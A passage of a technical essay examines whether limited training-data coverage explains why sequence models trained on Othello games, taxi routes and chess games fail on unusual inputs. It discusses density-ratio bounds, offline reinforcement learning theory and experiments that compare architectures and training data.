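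The paper argues that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, but its theorem also requires the training loss to have a single minimum and the matrix I_S to be invertible. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network changes the weights without changing the function, so the minimum is not unique. The lack of a unique minimum may be a mild problem, since the paper extends its result to a model in which a set of parameters and its negative fit equally well.

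A more serious problem arises if some change to the weights alters test predictions but no training predictions. I_S is then not invertible, and the theorem gives no guarantee. This is more likely with expressive families. A family that contains every possible function contains the right one, but its members can agree on every input between 0 and 1 and still differ by any amount between 2 and 3.

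For a sequence model, the question is whether the training data determine the parts of the network that the test relies on. The rule for flipping discs is the same everywhere on an Othello board, so a network that used one shared computation for the whole board could learn the rule from ordinary positions and apply it in strange ones. A network can share less computation across a street map, because no general rule determines whether a street runs north from a particular intersection. It might still learn each street from ordinary rides and then track its position correctly through a detour.

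### Comparing functions instead of inputs

The density ratio allows for every possible pattern of errors, including one in which all errors fall where the ratio is highest. But a learner chooses from a limited class of functions, which may contain none with that pattern. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a coefficient that takes this into account. The class here consists of value functions, which estimate the total reward that will follow an action. The paper divides each function's error under the policy of interest by its error on the data, and the coefficient is the largest quotient.

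Song and colleagues' coefficient is an average Bellman error divided by a root-mean-square Bellman error. The Bellman error is the difference between a value estimate at one step and the reward plus the estimated value at the next. In a single-step problem, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of the coefficient is at most the largest density ratio. Song and colleagues show that for value functions that are linear in known features, the coefficient can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite.

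The same idea carries over to next-move prediction, although the paper doesn't apply it there. The corresponding number is the largest ratio of legal-move error on the test to error on the training distribution, among all networks that training could produce. The basic bound holds for each network separately, so this number cannot exceed the largest density ratio. For straight lines and squared error, the number is about 50, because the difference between a fitted line and the true one is itself a line, and the mean square of any line between 2 and 3 is at most about 50 times its mean square between 0 and 1. Nobody has worked out the number for a transformer trained on Othello or taxi rides. It would depend on the architecture and the training method as well as the data.

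Fixing the class of functions and the ratio still does not determine the outcome. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) compare two methods for fitting noisy measurements with functions from a large, smooth family. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on roughness. Constrained least squares minimises only the squared error, among functions whose roughness does not exceed a fixed limit.

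When the density ratio is at most B, kernel ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty has the best possible worst-case error, up to a logarithmic factor. For many common kernels, its error bound depends on B and the sample size n mainly through n/B, so B = 10 raises the bound about as much as losing nine tenths of the data. Without covariate shift, the error of constrained least squares shrinks at the same rate as that of the penalised method. Under covariate shift, constrained least squares can be strictly worse, even if its limit on roughness exactly fits the true function. Roughly, it picks the allowed function that best fits the training data, and that function may be far from the truth under the test distribution.

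Ma and colleagues also treat density ratios that are unbounded but have a finite average square. For this case, they weight each training example by its density ratio, capped at a maximum, and again achieve a rate close to the best possible.

These theorems concern kernel regression, so they don't establish which training method suits a transformer. They prove that two learners with the same data and the same shift can have different test errors for reasons that the density ratio cannot capture.

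### Good coverage and poor value estimates

In offline reinforcement learning, learning can fail even when coverage is good. Chen and Jiang conjectured that concentrability and realizability together are not enough for a learner to find a good policy from a reasonable amount of data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They constructed environments with up to S states and two actions, where the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 and a class of only two functions contains the value function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples to avoid losing a constant fraction of the largest possible reward. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no sample size that depends only on the concentrability coefficient and the size of the function class is always sufficient.

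The construction relies on what the paper calls over-coverage, where the data include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Legal game transcripts cannot contain unreachable states, but Foster and colleagues have a related theorem for policy-generated data, in which the number of samples must grow either with a power of S or exponentially with the coefficient or the effective length of the problem.

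Both theorems assume that the learner sees isolated steps, but games and rides come as complete sequences. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) show in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that this difference can be decisive. If the learner sees complete sequences, and the value function of every policy is linear in d known features, the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with d, the length of the problem and the concentrability coefficient, and does not depend on the number of states. They also cite a 2024 lower bound by Jia and colleagues, which applies even to complete sequences when only the value function of the policy under evaluation is linear.

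Small approximation errors can also cause much larger losses. Chen and Jiang's guarantee relied on completeness. In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) consider linear functions that satisfy a similar condition only up to an error ε. They prove that the loss can be of order √ε even when the data cover the comparison policy well, so an error of 0.0001 can lead to a loss of around 0.01.

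In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) looked for such problems in practice. They trained networks on six standard control tasks and kept the features from the last hidden layer. They then tried to estimate the final policy's value from recorded data, using a linear function of those features. The data always included a million samples from that policy, plus up to two million from random behaviour.

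The extra data made the estimates worse. One method's typical error rose from 2.2 to 16.9 on a task with a hopping robot, where the average value was about 321, and from 13.9 to 67.8 on a task with a walking robot, where the average value was about 337. At least a third of the samples still came from the target policy, so the density ratio between that policy and the data stayed at or below about 3, which is excellent coverage in the sense of the basic bound.

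Another method, fitted Q-iteration, also got worse as the researchers added random data, and in some cases its error grew exponentially across rounds. Errors can compound because each round builds on the previous estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that this growth stops if a form of completeness holds, or if the data distribution stays very close to the one the target policy produces.

The one-step bound still holds. A density ratio of 3 still means that the average squared error under the target policy is at most three times the average squared error on the data. Value learning fails to keep the error on the data small, because the recorded steps do not contain the correct long-run values. Next-move prediction does not have this difficulty, because the data contain the move to predict. The failures of value learning are therefore poor evidence that a board or map model will fail.

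### From a limit to a prediction

A coverage bound can rule out large test errors, but it cannot establish that a model will make them. When the prefix ratio is enormous, as it is for a detour ride, the model could have any test error, including zero.

Ge et al. and Ma et al. prove lower bounds for the hardest problem in a family, showing that every method does badly on at least one of many possible true functions. But Othello has only one set of rules and Manhattan only one map, so these bounds don't rule out that a particular learner suits either problem very well.

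The coverage explanation yields a prediction only with a further premise about how error depends on the amount of relevant training data. In the earlier example, long detours make up 1% of training inputs and 20% of test inputs, and the training-distribution error is 0.1%. Suppose that the error on each kind of input is inversely proportional to the number of training examples of that kind, with the same constant for all kinds, and that training on one kind does not help with another. If there are only two kinds, detours and ordinary inputs, the model fails on 5% of detours and about 0.05% of ordinary inputs, so the predicted test error is 1.04%.

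Now divide the ordinary inputs into 99 kinds, each with 1% of the training inputs. Every kind, detours included, has the same number of examples, so the model fails on 0.1% of each. The predicted test error is then 0.1%. The data, the shift and the learning rule are the same in both calculations, and only the division into kinds has changed. (The learning rule is an assumption for the sake of the example, and no source fits it to a board or map model.)

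The coverage explanation therefore needs independent evidence about which inputs a network treats as alike. If researchers group the inputs after seeing where the model fails, almost any failure can look like a shortage of data.

### Inputs that training never produced

When an input has no chance of appearing in training, the density ratio is infinite and the training loss does not directly constrain the prediction for that input. Several functions may fit the training data equally well but disagree on this input. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others.

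Song and colleagues describe a small example, taken from earlier work, in which this choice determines whether the agent earns any reward. An agent starts in state A and can move left to state B or right to state C. Both actions in B earn a reward of 1, but only one action in C does. The data fully cover an optimal policy, which goes left, but include no visits to C, so the agent cannot learn from them which action is rewarded there. Two value functions fit the data equally well and differ only in which action they favour in C. Both give the moves to B and C the same value, because each predicts a reward of 1 for the action it favours in C. If the agent breaks this tie arbitrarily by going right, and its value function favours the wrong action, it earns nothing.

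Taxi models trained only on shortest paths face many such inputs, because a ride that doubles back has probability zero in their training data. In random Othello games, every legal prefix has some chance of appearing, so none has an infinite ratio. This difference matters little in practice, because a finite set of games omits almost all long prefixes. Othello-GPT must therefore already rely on inductive bias when it predicts legal moves in a new random game, and there the bias evidently favours a good solution.

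### Coverage of responses

Some recent work on language models uses "coverage" in a different sense. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a pre-trained model gives good responses enough probability for later methods to find them. One such method, Best-of-N, draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the best. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. A low value is good because the model then seldom makes responses from the data distribution too rare to turn up in about N attempts.

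The coverage profile compares the data's probabilities with the model's on the same prompts, whereas the density ratio in the basic bound doesn't involve the model. A model can have the best possible coverage profile even when half of its outputs are illegal. Suppose a taxi model produces a ride from the data distribution half the time and an illegal ride the other half. Every ride in the data is then exactly twice as likely under the data distribution as under the model, so the coverage profile is zero, the best possible value, for any N above 2. With a program to check the rides, Best-of-N would soon find a legal one.

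Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training tends to produce good coverage, as they define it, and that their measure avoids a dependence on sequence length that affects total log loss. Their result concerns which responses the model can produce, and does not guarantee how the model will continue a prefix that an opponent or a detour has forced on it.

### Whether anyone has measured the ratios

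No published study appears to have computed density ratios for a board-game or street-map model, though for some models this would be straightforward. If a program generated the training games by choosing uniformly at random among the legal moves, the probability of any prefix is 1 divided by the product of the numbers of legal moves at each step. If another program generates the test games, their probabilities can be computed too, which gives the exact ratio. The same would work for random taxi rides if the rule that generated them is known.

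Championship Othello and human chess are harder because nobody knows the probability that a person will play a given sequence of moves. A trained network's predictions could serve as an estimate, but they are likely to be least accurate for rare prefixes, where the ratio is largest.

The problem also arises outside games. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* that much of the theory assumes density ratios are either bounded or known exactly, and that both assumptions often fail in practice. In their simplest example, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test density is −log x. The ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0, but its average square is 2, so the milder bound still applies.

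Their method estimates such ratios from unlabelled samples of training and test inputs, using a kernel, which is a formula that scores how similar two inputs are. A reasonable kernel is easy to find for numbers between 0 and 1. For prefixes, the choice of kernel would affect which ratio the method estimates. A kernel that compares final positions would give something close to the state ratio, and one that compares whole move lists would come closer to the prefix ratio.

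## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test the coverage explanation without computing density ratios by training one network on data that cover many situations and another on data that cover few, then giving both the same unusual inputs. Vafa and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 for taxi rides and for Othello, and in both settings the networks trained on random moves handled the unusual inputs much better. But the data sets also differ in ways other than coverage, so it is hard to attribute the result to coverage alone.

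### Three kinds of taxi ride

For the shortest-path data, Vafa and colleagues took the pick-up and drop-off points of real New York taxi journeys from early 2014 and joined each pair by the shortest route, which gave 2.9 million rides. For the noisy version, they lengthened every street by a random amount, as traffic might, and recalculated the routes. They did this with 50 different sets of delays and collected 31 million rides. They generated the random walks without using real journeys. A program picked a starting intersection and a length between 3 and 100, then chose a legal turn at random at each step. Each of the 91 million rides has the walk's stopping point as its destination.

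These data sets contain very different prefixes. For a given origin and destination, the shortest-path data contain one route, and the noisy data contain up to 50. The random-walk data can contain any legal route of a permitted length.

The resulting models score almost the same on the usual measures. Each model's top prediction is legal almost 100% of the time on held-out rides of the kind it was trained on. Without disturbances, 96% to 99% of the models' rides are valid, and the shortest-path model finds the true shortest route 97% of the time.

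### Looking beyond the next turn

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking only the next move is a weak test because many different states allow the same next moves. They build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states. The theorem implies that for any two states that really differ, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, though the continuation may be long.

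The game of dropping discs into seven columns shows the idea, this time with room for only three discs in each column. The moves 1, 1 put two discs in the first column, and the moves 1, 2 put one disc in each of the first two. All seven columns are still open in both states, so the same single moves are legal next. The two-move continuation 1, 1 distinguishes the states because it is illegal in the first, where column 1 has room for only one more disc, and legal in the second. The moves 2, 1 lead to the same state as 1, 2, so exactly the same continuations should be legal after both.

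The sequence compression metric uses pairs like the last one, in which two prefixes lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one prefix and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A pair fails if the model rejects any continuation, and the score is the average pass rate.

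The sequence distinction metric tests a model on two prefixes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of continuations valid after only one of the prefixes that the model accepts after that prefix and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

A model that gives every column a probability of one seventh treats all prefixes alike, so it passes every compression test but has a distinction recall of zero. A model that treated every prefix as a separate case could have the opposite fault. Vafa and colleagues therefore report both metrics and a detour test. The table shows results for detours that, at a given share of steps, force the legal move the model ranks lowest. Li and colleagues trained the two Othello models.

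| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
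| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |

A low compression score can mean that the rest of the ride is difficult, even if the model represents the two prefixes as ending in the same place. The random-walk taxi model scores 100% when the continuations are one turn long and 50% on the full test. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of prefixes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The score fell from 98% to 17%, although the network's activations still identified the shared intersection after both prefixes in 99.8% of cases. A high score can also be misleading, since one barely trained network scored 40% when only 1.8% of its rides between distant points kept to real streets.

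The detour results are easier to interpret. A shortest-path ride has about 38 turns, so with detours at 1% of steps, about 32% of rides should contain at least one forced turn. The share of valid rides fell by 33 percentage points. A single forced turn was apparently enough to ruin nearly every ride that had one. (No source makes this estimate. It assumes that test rides are as long as training rides, and the measured share has a standard error of 5 points.)

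These results fit a shortage of prefixes in the training data, or of some summary of them, much better than a shortage of places. The shortest-path rides cross each intersection about 24,000 times on average, though surely very unevenly, and a forced turn moves the taxi only one street off its route.

By the same arithmetic, about 45% of 60-move Othello games contain at least one forced move at the 1% rate, and 30% of games became invalid. The championship model therefore continued to play legally after some forced moves, but not many. Its games without forced moves were all legal, even though its legal-move error on held-out championship games is 5.17%. Games made up entirely of the model's own moves presumably stay on lines that it predicts well.

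Vafa and colleagues also tried milder detours, which replace the model's choice with a random legal turn. With detours at three quarters of the steps, 74% of the random-walk model's rides stayed valid, compared with 51% when the test forced the model's lowest-ranked turns. The coverage explanation predicts that random detours do less harm, because the turns in this model's training data were also random. Random detours still differ from the training data, because the stated destination of a training walk is wherever the taxi ended up, whereas a taxi detoured at random has no tendency to reach a destination fixed in advance.

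### The same taxi models in 2026

The models trained on noisy shortest paths and on random walks have the same size, 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so Beckmann and colleagues could compare how the two data sets shaped the networks' internal activations. To read the taxi's position, they averaged a network's activations at each intersection over training rides, then matched new activations to the nearest average. They counted an intersection as decoded if this method identified it correctly on at least 90% of visits in held-out rides.

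The share of intersections that passed rose from 17.1% with noisy shortest paths to 99.6% with random walks. The share whose average activation gave exactly the right set of legal turns rose from 22.3% to 99.4%; always guessing the most common set would score 9.6%. In the detour test, which here required the taxi to stop at its destination, success rose from 0.2% to 63.1%. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that data appear to matter most in their comparison, ahead of architecture and training objective.

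The representation of direction changed much less. Both networks contain a signal for the direction of the destination, and editing it steers the taxi. The median difference between the intended direction and the taxi's actual direction was 23.2° with noisy shortest paths and 18.1° with random walks, compared with 90° by chance. A network can evidently learn about direction from rides that head for their destination, even if it learns little about individual intersections from them.

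The 17.1% figure probably understates how much the noisy-path network encodes, since Vafa and colleagues' linear probe recovered the current intersection from the same model 92% of the time. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the shortest-path model, a probe identified the position in 92.3% of cases and their averages in only 53.9%. But the effect of interventions also depended on the training data. When they edited the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the noisy-path network produced the turn that would reach the destination from there in 31.5% of cases, up from 6.3% without the edit. For random-walk networks, the rate rose from almost zero to between 82% and 87%.

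Beckmann and colleagues decoded each model's position on held-out rides of the kind it was trained on, so covariate shift does not explain the noisy-path network's weak position code. The network's legal-move error does not reveal this weakness either, because its top predictions on such rides are almost always legal. A coverage bound starts from that low error and does not explain how the network achieves it. The noisy-path data seem to let a network predict legal turns without keeping a clear record of the current intersection, which may be why the network performs so poorly once the ride leaves its usual route.

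### More data or more varied data

The data sets also differ in size, so the random-walk model might do better because it had more rides. Two comparisons count against this explanation. The noisy-path data contain ten times as many rides as the shortest-path data, and the network trained on them has about 17 times as many parameters, yet it handles detours no better than the shortest-path model. The noisy-path model also read more tokens than the random-walk model, 8.4 billion over five passes compared with 4.7 billion in a single pass. Not counting repeated passes, however, the random-walk data contain 2.8 times as many tokens. Training the same network on only 31 million random walks would show whether that difference matters.

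The imbalance is far larger in Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) count 132,588 championship games and 23.8 million random ones in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, a ratio of about 1 to 180. They trained seven kinds of language model on samples of different sizes and measured the legal-move error on held-out games of the same kind. The table gives the range across the seven models without prior training on text.

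| Training games | Error, championship | Error, random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8% | 35.6–73.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 23.7–37.8% |
| 132,588 | 3.6–5.7% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6–21.2% |
| 2 million | – | 7.7–16.3% |
| 23.8 million | – | below 0.1% |

With 20,000 training games of each kind, all seven models made fewer illegal predictions on championship games than on random games. Training on 200,000 random games still left a higher error than training on 132,588 championship games. The two sets of results come from different tests, so they don't show that models learn the rules better from championship games. Strong players visit a narrower range of positions, so a network needs fewer games to do well on other games like theirs.

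The figures show that the robust Othello model needed its very large data set. If errors were independent, a network with a 14% error rate per move would get through a 60-move game without an illegal prediction less than once in a thousand tries. A model trained on 200,000 random games would then fail most games even without detours. Vafa and colleagues' comparison of championship and random games therefore mixes the effect of spread with that of quantity, and no result in either paper separates the two. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity use equal numbers of random and high-quality human games, 500,000 of each, before testing the models against adversaries.

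The coverage explanation also needs a premise about how error depends on the amount of data, and the random-game curve provides evidence about this. For GPT-2, the smallest of the decoder models, going from 2,000 games to 2 million reduced the error from 49.2% to 10.4%, a factor of less than five. If error were inversely proportional to the number of games, it would have fallen by a factor of a thousand. The next twelvefold increase in games reduced the error by a factor of more than 100, so no single power law fits both ranges. One possible reason is that the network learns a general rule for flipping discs only once it has enough games. Another is that the networks with more games also trained for more steps.

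### Othello players with a favourite corner

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2023), a study of whether a network would encode a player's habits, changes coverage more cleanly. Baldwin generated five million Othello games by players who each favoured one of the four corners. At every turn, the player took the legal move nearest to the favoured corner 80% of the time and otherwise picked a legal move at random. He trained one network on these games and a second network of the same design on five million games of uniformly random play.

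From this we can roughly calculate the prefix ratio, which Baldwin doesn't do. If there are k legal moves, uniform play picks each with probability 1/k, and a biased player picks each unpreferred move with probability 0.2/k, so an unpreferred move is five times rarer in the biased games. Twenty unpreferred moves in a row give a prefix ratio of 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴.

That is an upper limit for twenty moves, because some moves in a uniformly random game will happen to be preferred ones. With ten legal moves at each turn, about two in twenty would be, and each of those lowers the ratio by a factor of about eight. The result is still around 60 billion. (This treats the favoured corner as known. The mix of four corners changes the figure, but with several legal moves per turn the ratio stays very large.)

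The network trained on biased games predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time on games biased the same way and 98.6% of the time on uniformly random games. The network trained on uniformly random games reached 99.8% on games of that kind. Bias in the training data thus raised the rate of illegal predictions on uniformly random games about sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%.

This result supports the coverage explanation only in part. The error rose where the training data were thin, as the explanation predicts, and both networks trained on the same amount of data. But the increase is tiny compared with the prefix ratio. A basic bound that multiplies a training-distribution error of 0.2% by 10¹⁴ allows every prediction to be illegal. The network must have applied much of what it learned from biased games to sequences that biased players would almost never produce. Baldwin also found that linear probes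 could still read the network's board representation accurately, and that editing single squares in it still changed the network's predictions.

Several differences could explain why Baldwin's model held up so well when the championship model collapsed after a few forced moves. Baldwin had about 40 times as many games, and his test used random moves rather than the model's lowest-ranked ones, though the championship model did just as badly under random detours. His games also differ from expert games in a way unrelated to how often a position occurs.

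### When expert data hide the rules

Suppose a taxi is at an intersection with streets running north and east, and the shortest route to its destination goes east. In the shortest-path data, the next turn is always east, so the data never show the taxi turning north, even though there is a street, or west, where there is no street. A network that predicts these rides perfectly gives both turns a probability of zero, and training never rewards it for distinguishing the possible turn from the impossible one.

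In the random walks, a taxi that can legally turn only north or east sometimes goes north and sometimes east, but never west. The correct prediction therefore gives some probability to every legal turn and none to any other, so learning to predict the next turn is nearly the same task as learning which streets exist. The same is true of legal moves in random Othello games. Championship games resemble the shortest paths, because champions play neither terrible moves nor illegal ones.

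Switching from expert to random data changes both the inputs and the target. The network sees a wider range of prefixes, which is a change in coverage. The target also changes, because the recorded moves now indicate which moves are legal after each prefix. Covariate shift describes only the change in prefixes. A network trained to predict expert moves and then tested on which moves are legal is being tested on a different task, even if every test prefix is familiar.

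The problem is worst for the distinction metric, whose recall compares the continuations a model accepts with all legal continuations. A model that had learned shortest-path rides perfectly would reject the turn north in the example, which would lower its recall. The low recall of the expert-trained models in Vafa and colleagues' table is therefore partly a result of how the metric is defined. The compression metric has a related problem with championship Othello. Two move orders can lead to the same board but suggest players of different strength, so a good predictor might give a risky reply a different probability after each.

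The detour test is fairer, because the model only has to choose a legal move, and an expert's move is always legal. But a network can achieve low error on the training distribution by learning one good move per position and none of the other legal moves. After a detour, there are no expert data to show what comes next, and the network may know little about the rules. A shortage of prefixes and an uninformative target would each lead to the failures that Vafa and colleagues observed.

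When a position in Baldwin's biased games has ten legal moves, each unpreferred one is still played 2% of the time, while illegal moves are never played. The training target therefore still distinguishes legal moves from illegal ones, though less strongly. If this matters as much as the prefixes do, it would help explain why his network coped so well with the bias. The comparison with championship games can't show whether it does, because the amount of data also differs.

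Researchers could separate the two changes by training two networks on the same championship prefixes, one with the champion's next move as the target and the other with a random legal move. Any difference in their legal-move error after forced moves would then come from the target. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a study of language models that play board games, uses a similar design. Its four training sets share one pool of positions from random play and differ in which moves they show and whether they include written reasoning. But its prompts include the board and a list of legal moves, and it measures playing strength and variety rather than knowledge of the rules.

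Whether shortest paths or random walks make better training data depends on the task. *Learning to Navigate Wikipedia by Taking Random Walks* (2022) trained networks to reach a target page by following links. On a graph of 200,000 pages, training on shortest paths worked better than training on random walks, especially when the target was 20 steps away. The networks were tested on finding a route to the target, which shortest paths demonstrate directly.

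### What random play leaves out

Random data can also have gaps, because skilled players steer towards situations that random players seldom reach. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured such a case with a different kind of model. A language model wrote the rules of a game as a program, and a search algorithm used the program to choose moves. When a game reached its move limit, one rule decided the winner by the pieces left. That rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

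A program without this rule could score perfectly when checked against random games. It agreed with the true rules in at least 98% of the states the search visited. Yet a player using an equivalent flawed program won only 40.4% of games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both players had them.

Aguilar Martín points out that if a situation has probability r of arising in each random game, the chance that it is missing from N such games is (1 − r)^N. When r is 2.5%, that chance is about 8% for 100 games and negligible for thousands. A rule this common would decide about 500,000 games in a training set of 20 million random games, the size of Othello-GPT's. The gap matters for such a model only if skilled play often reaches positions that are many more orders of magnitude rarer in random play. A situation that arises once in 100 million random games would probably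 be absent from those 20 million, even if it were common in expert play.

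## Experiments that keep the data and change the model or its training objective

Switching from championship games to random ones changes the prefixes, the target and usually the number of examples at once. Researchers can avoid this by training several networks on the same sequences and giving them all the same test, so that each test prefix has the same density ratio for every network. If one network still fails twenty times as often as another, the difference must come from the networks or their training.

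### The same chess games for every architecture

The cleanest experiment of this kind is *Chess-World-Model*, which Walker and Lyons built from games on the website Lichess. After every move, their networks output the complete state as 75 labels. Sixty-four give what is on each square, and the other 11 cover the side to move, castling rights, a special pawn capture called en passant, and two move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

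One set of test games comes from human players, and another comes from a program that picks uniformly among the legal moves. The correct answer after a given prefix is the same in both sets, so this is strictly covariate shift, unlike the comparison with championship games, where the target also changes. However, the training procedure supplies the board, so the experiment does not test a representation that emerges from predicting moves.

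On average, random games last 328 moves and the human test games last 69, counting each player's turn as one move. Walker and Lyons therefore also cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones. Only random games that lasted long enough could be matched to the longer human games, so the shortened set isn't a perfect sample of random play. Every move in the random games, as a pair of squares, also occurs in the training data, so unfamiliar tokens cannot explain any failures.

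Walker and Lyons compared four architectures: a transformer and three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A transformer can look back at all the earlier moves when making each prediction. The recurrent networks carry a fixed-size summary from one move to the next and update it with a matrix that depends on the move. They trained each architecture at four sizes, from about 3 million to about 40 million parameters, and chose the training settings based on results on human games.

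The table shows the share of positions with at least one wrong label, first on human games and then on random games of matched length. The number in brackets is the random-game error divided by the human-game error. The source does not report these ratios, but they follow from its accuracy figures.

| Architecture | About 8M parameters | About 18M | About 40M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 25.56% → 60.90% (2.4) | 0.14% → 7.49% (54) | 0.04% → 2.62% (66) |
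| SLiCE | 3.43% → 25.35% (7.4) | 0.15% → 5.60% (37) | 0.05% → 3.40% (68) |
| Mamba-3 | 1.87% → 18.38% (9.8) | 0.06% → 2.48% (41) | 0.01% → 0.97% (97) |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.88% → 11.57% (13) | 0.07% → 1.94% (28) | 0.04% → 1.29% (32) |

At the largest size, the networks got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions right on human games and 96.60% to 99.03% on random games of the same length. All 28 networks in the study, including some simplified variants, did worse on random games, as the coverage explanation predicts. But the error rate varied widely among networks trained on the same data. The smallest transformer was wrong on 88% of positions in random games, and the largest Mamba-3 on less than 1%.

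Walker and Lyons also checked how much of each test already occurs in the training games. In the human test games, about 83% of the prefixes and 77% of the positions (ignoring move counters) are new. The largest networks still got 99.93% to 99.98% of these unseen cases right. In the full-length random games, about 99% of prefixes and 98% of positions are new. As with Othello-GPT, a new prefix is not enough to cause many errors when it comes from the same source as the training data, and the same is true here of a new position. If a shortage of data explains the errors on random play, the training data must lack some broader kind of position or sequence, which the study doesn't identify.

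### Does a better start explain the difference?

A defender of the coverage explanation can reply that a better architecture only lowers the training-distribution error, which the basic bound multiplies, and that coverage determines the rest. If so, the ratios in the table should be about the same for every network.

Among networks with about 8 million parameters, the ratios range from 2.4 to 13, a spread too large for sampling error to explain. Part of the spread is a ceiling effect, because a network that is already wrong on 25.56% of human positions cannot have a ratio above 3.9.

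A fairer test compares networks that do about equally well on human games. At about 18 million parameters, the transformer has an error of 0.14% on human games and SLiCE has 0.15%, as does a similarly sized variant of Gated DeltaNet. On random games, the error is 7.49% for the transformer, 5.60% for SLiCE and 3.95% for the variant. The 95% intervals for the human-game errors are 0.11% to 0.18% for the transformer and 0.10% to 0.21% for the variant. Within these intervals, the transformer's error is at most 1.8 times the variant's, slightly less than the ratio of 1.9 on random games.

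The same variant also provides the best evidence for the defender's reply. It differs from the standard Gated DeltaNet only in that its update matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, so an update can shrink a stored quantity but not reverse its sign. This restriction raised the error on human games from 0.07% to 0.15% and on random games from 1.94% to 3.95%. Both errors roughly doubled, so the ratio between them hardly changed. At the largest size, the variant did slightly better than the standard version on random play.

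Across the table, networks with lower error on human games usually have lower error on random games too, but the error on random games falls much more slowly. Between the 8-million and 40-million sizes, the transformer's error fell by a factor of about 640 on human games and 23 on random games. The defender's reply explains much of the gap in random-game error between poor and good networks, but not the differences of up to a factor of two among networks that are equally good on human games.

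The ratios at the largest size are too rough to add much. Gated DeltaNet's human-game error of 0.04% could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.10%, which puts its ratio between 13 and 129. On the separate human games that Walker and Lyons used to select models, its error was 0.002%, which would give a ratio of 645. They also report a single training run for each final setting, so their intervals omit variation between runs.

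None of these ratios threatens the bound, because the largest density ratio over prefixes is certainly far higher.

### Longer games

The ranking changes when the random games run to their natural end. The largest Gated DeltaNet is second best on the shortened games, at 98.71%, but worst on the full-length games, at 61.19%. On the full-length games, Mamba-3 scores 81.13%, SLiCE 73.46% and the transformer 72.93%.

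Gated DeltaNet has trouble mainly with the two counters, which record the current move number and the time since the last capture or pawn move. It gets both right in only 65.92% of positions, compared with 84.85% for the transformer. It does better than the transformer on the 64 squares, at 87.44% to 81.25%. The counters barely affect which moves are legal, so a test of legal moves might have ranked Gated DeltaNet above the transformer.

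Gated DeltaNet's accuracy also drops abruptly, from 86.80% of positions between moves 160 and 180 to 13.23% between moves 240 and 260. In that later range, the transformer still gets 72.82% right and Mamba-3 gets 88.26%. By moves 500 to 520, all four networks get 0% of positions right, although at least 93% of their individual labels are still correct.

Coverage plausibly explains why all four networks collapse. The training games average about 67 moves, so games of 500 moves, and the counter values they reach, must be extremely rare among them. But coverage doesn't explain why one network collapses before move 260 and the others last longer, because all four trained on the same games.

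### Shortcut solutions

An earlier theoretical result may help explain why architectures respond differently to the same gap in the data. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied systems with a finite number of states, in which each input changes the current state by a fixed rule. The obvious way to track such a system is to apply the rule once per input. A six-layer transformer can't do that for a 69-move game, because each layer adds only one step of sequential computation. It has to use a method with fewer sequential steps than moves, which Liu, Ash and colleagues call a shortcut.

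"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite-state system has a shortcut, meaning a way for a transformer to track the state using far fewer layers than there are inputs in a long sequence. Each input defines a table that gives the next state for every current state. Two successive tables can be combined into one, so six rounds of combining pairs cover 64 inputs. The number of layers therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, though the network must be wider if there are more states. Many systems have even shallower solutions. In experiments, transformers learned shortcuts through ordinary training, but these could break down on sequences unlike the training data.

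A shortcut can change what coverage means. Suppose a network reads a 100-digit string of zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones is odd. A recurrent network could keep one bit and flip it whenever it reads a one. A transformer could instead take a shortcut by adding up all the ones at once and learning which totals are odd.

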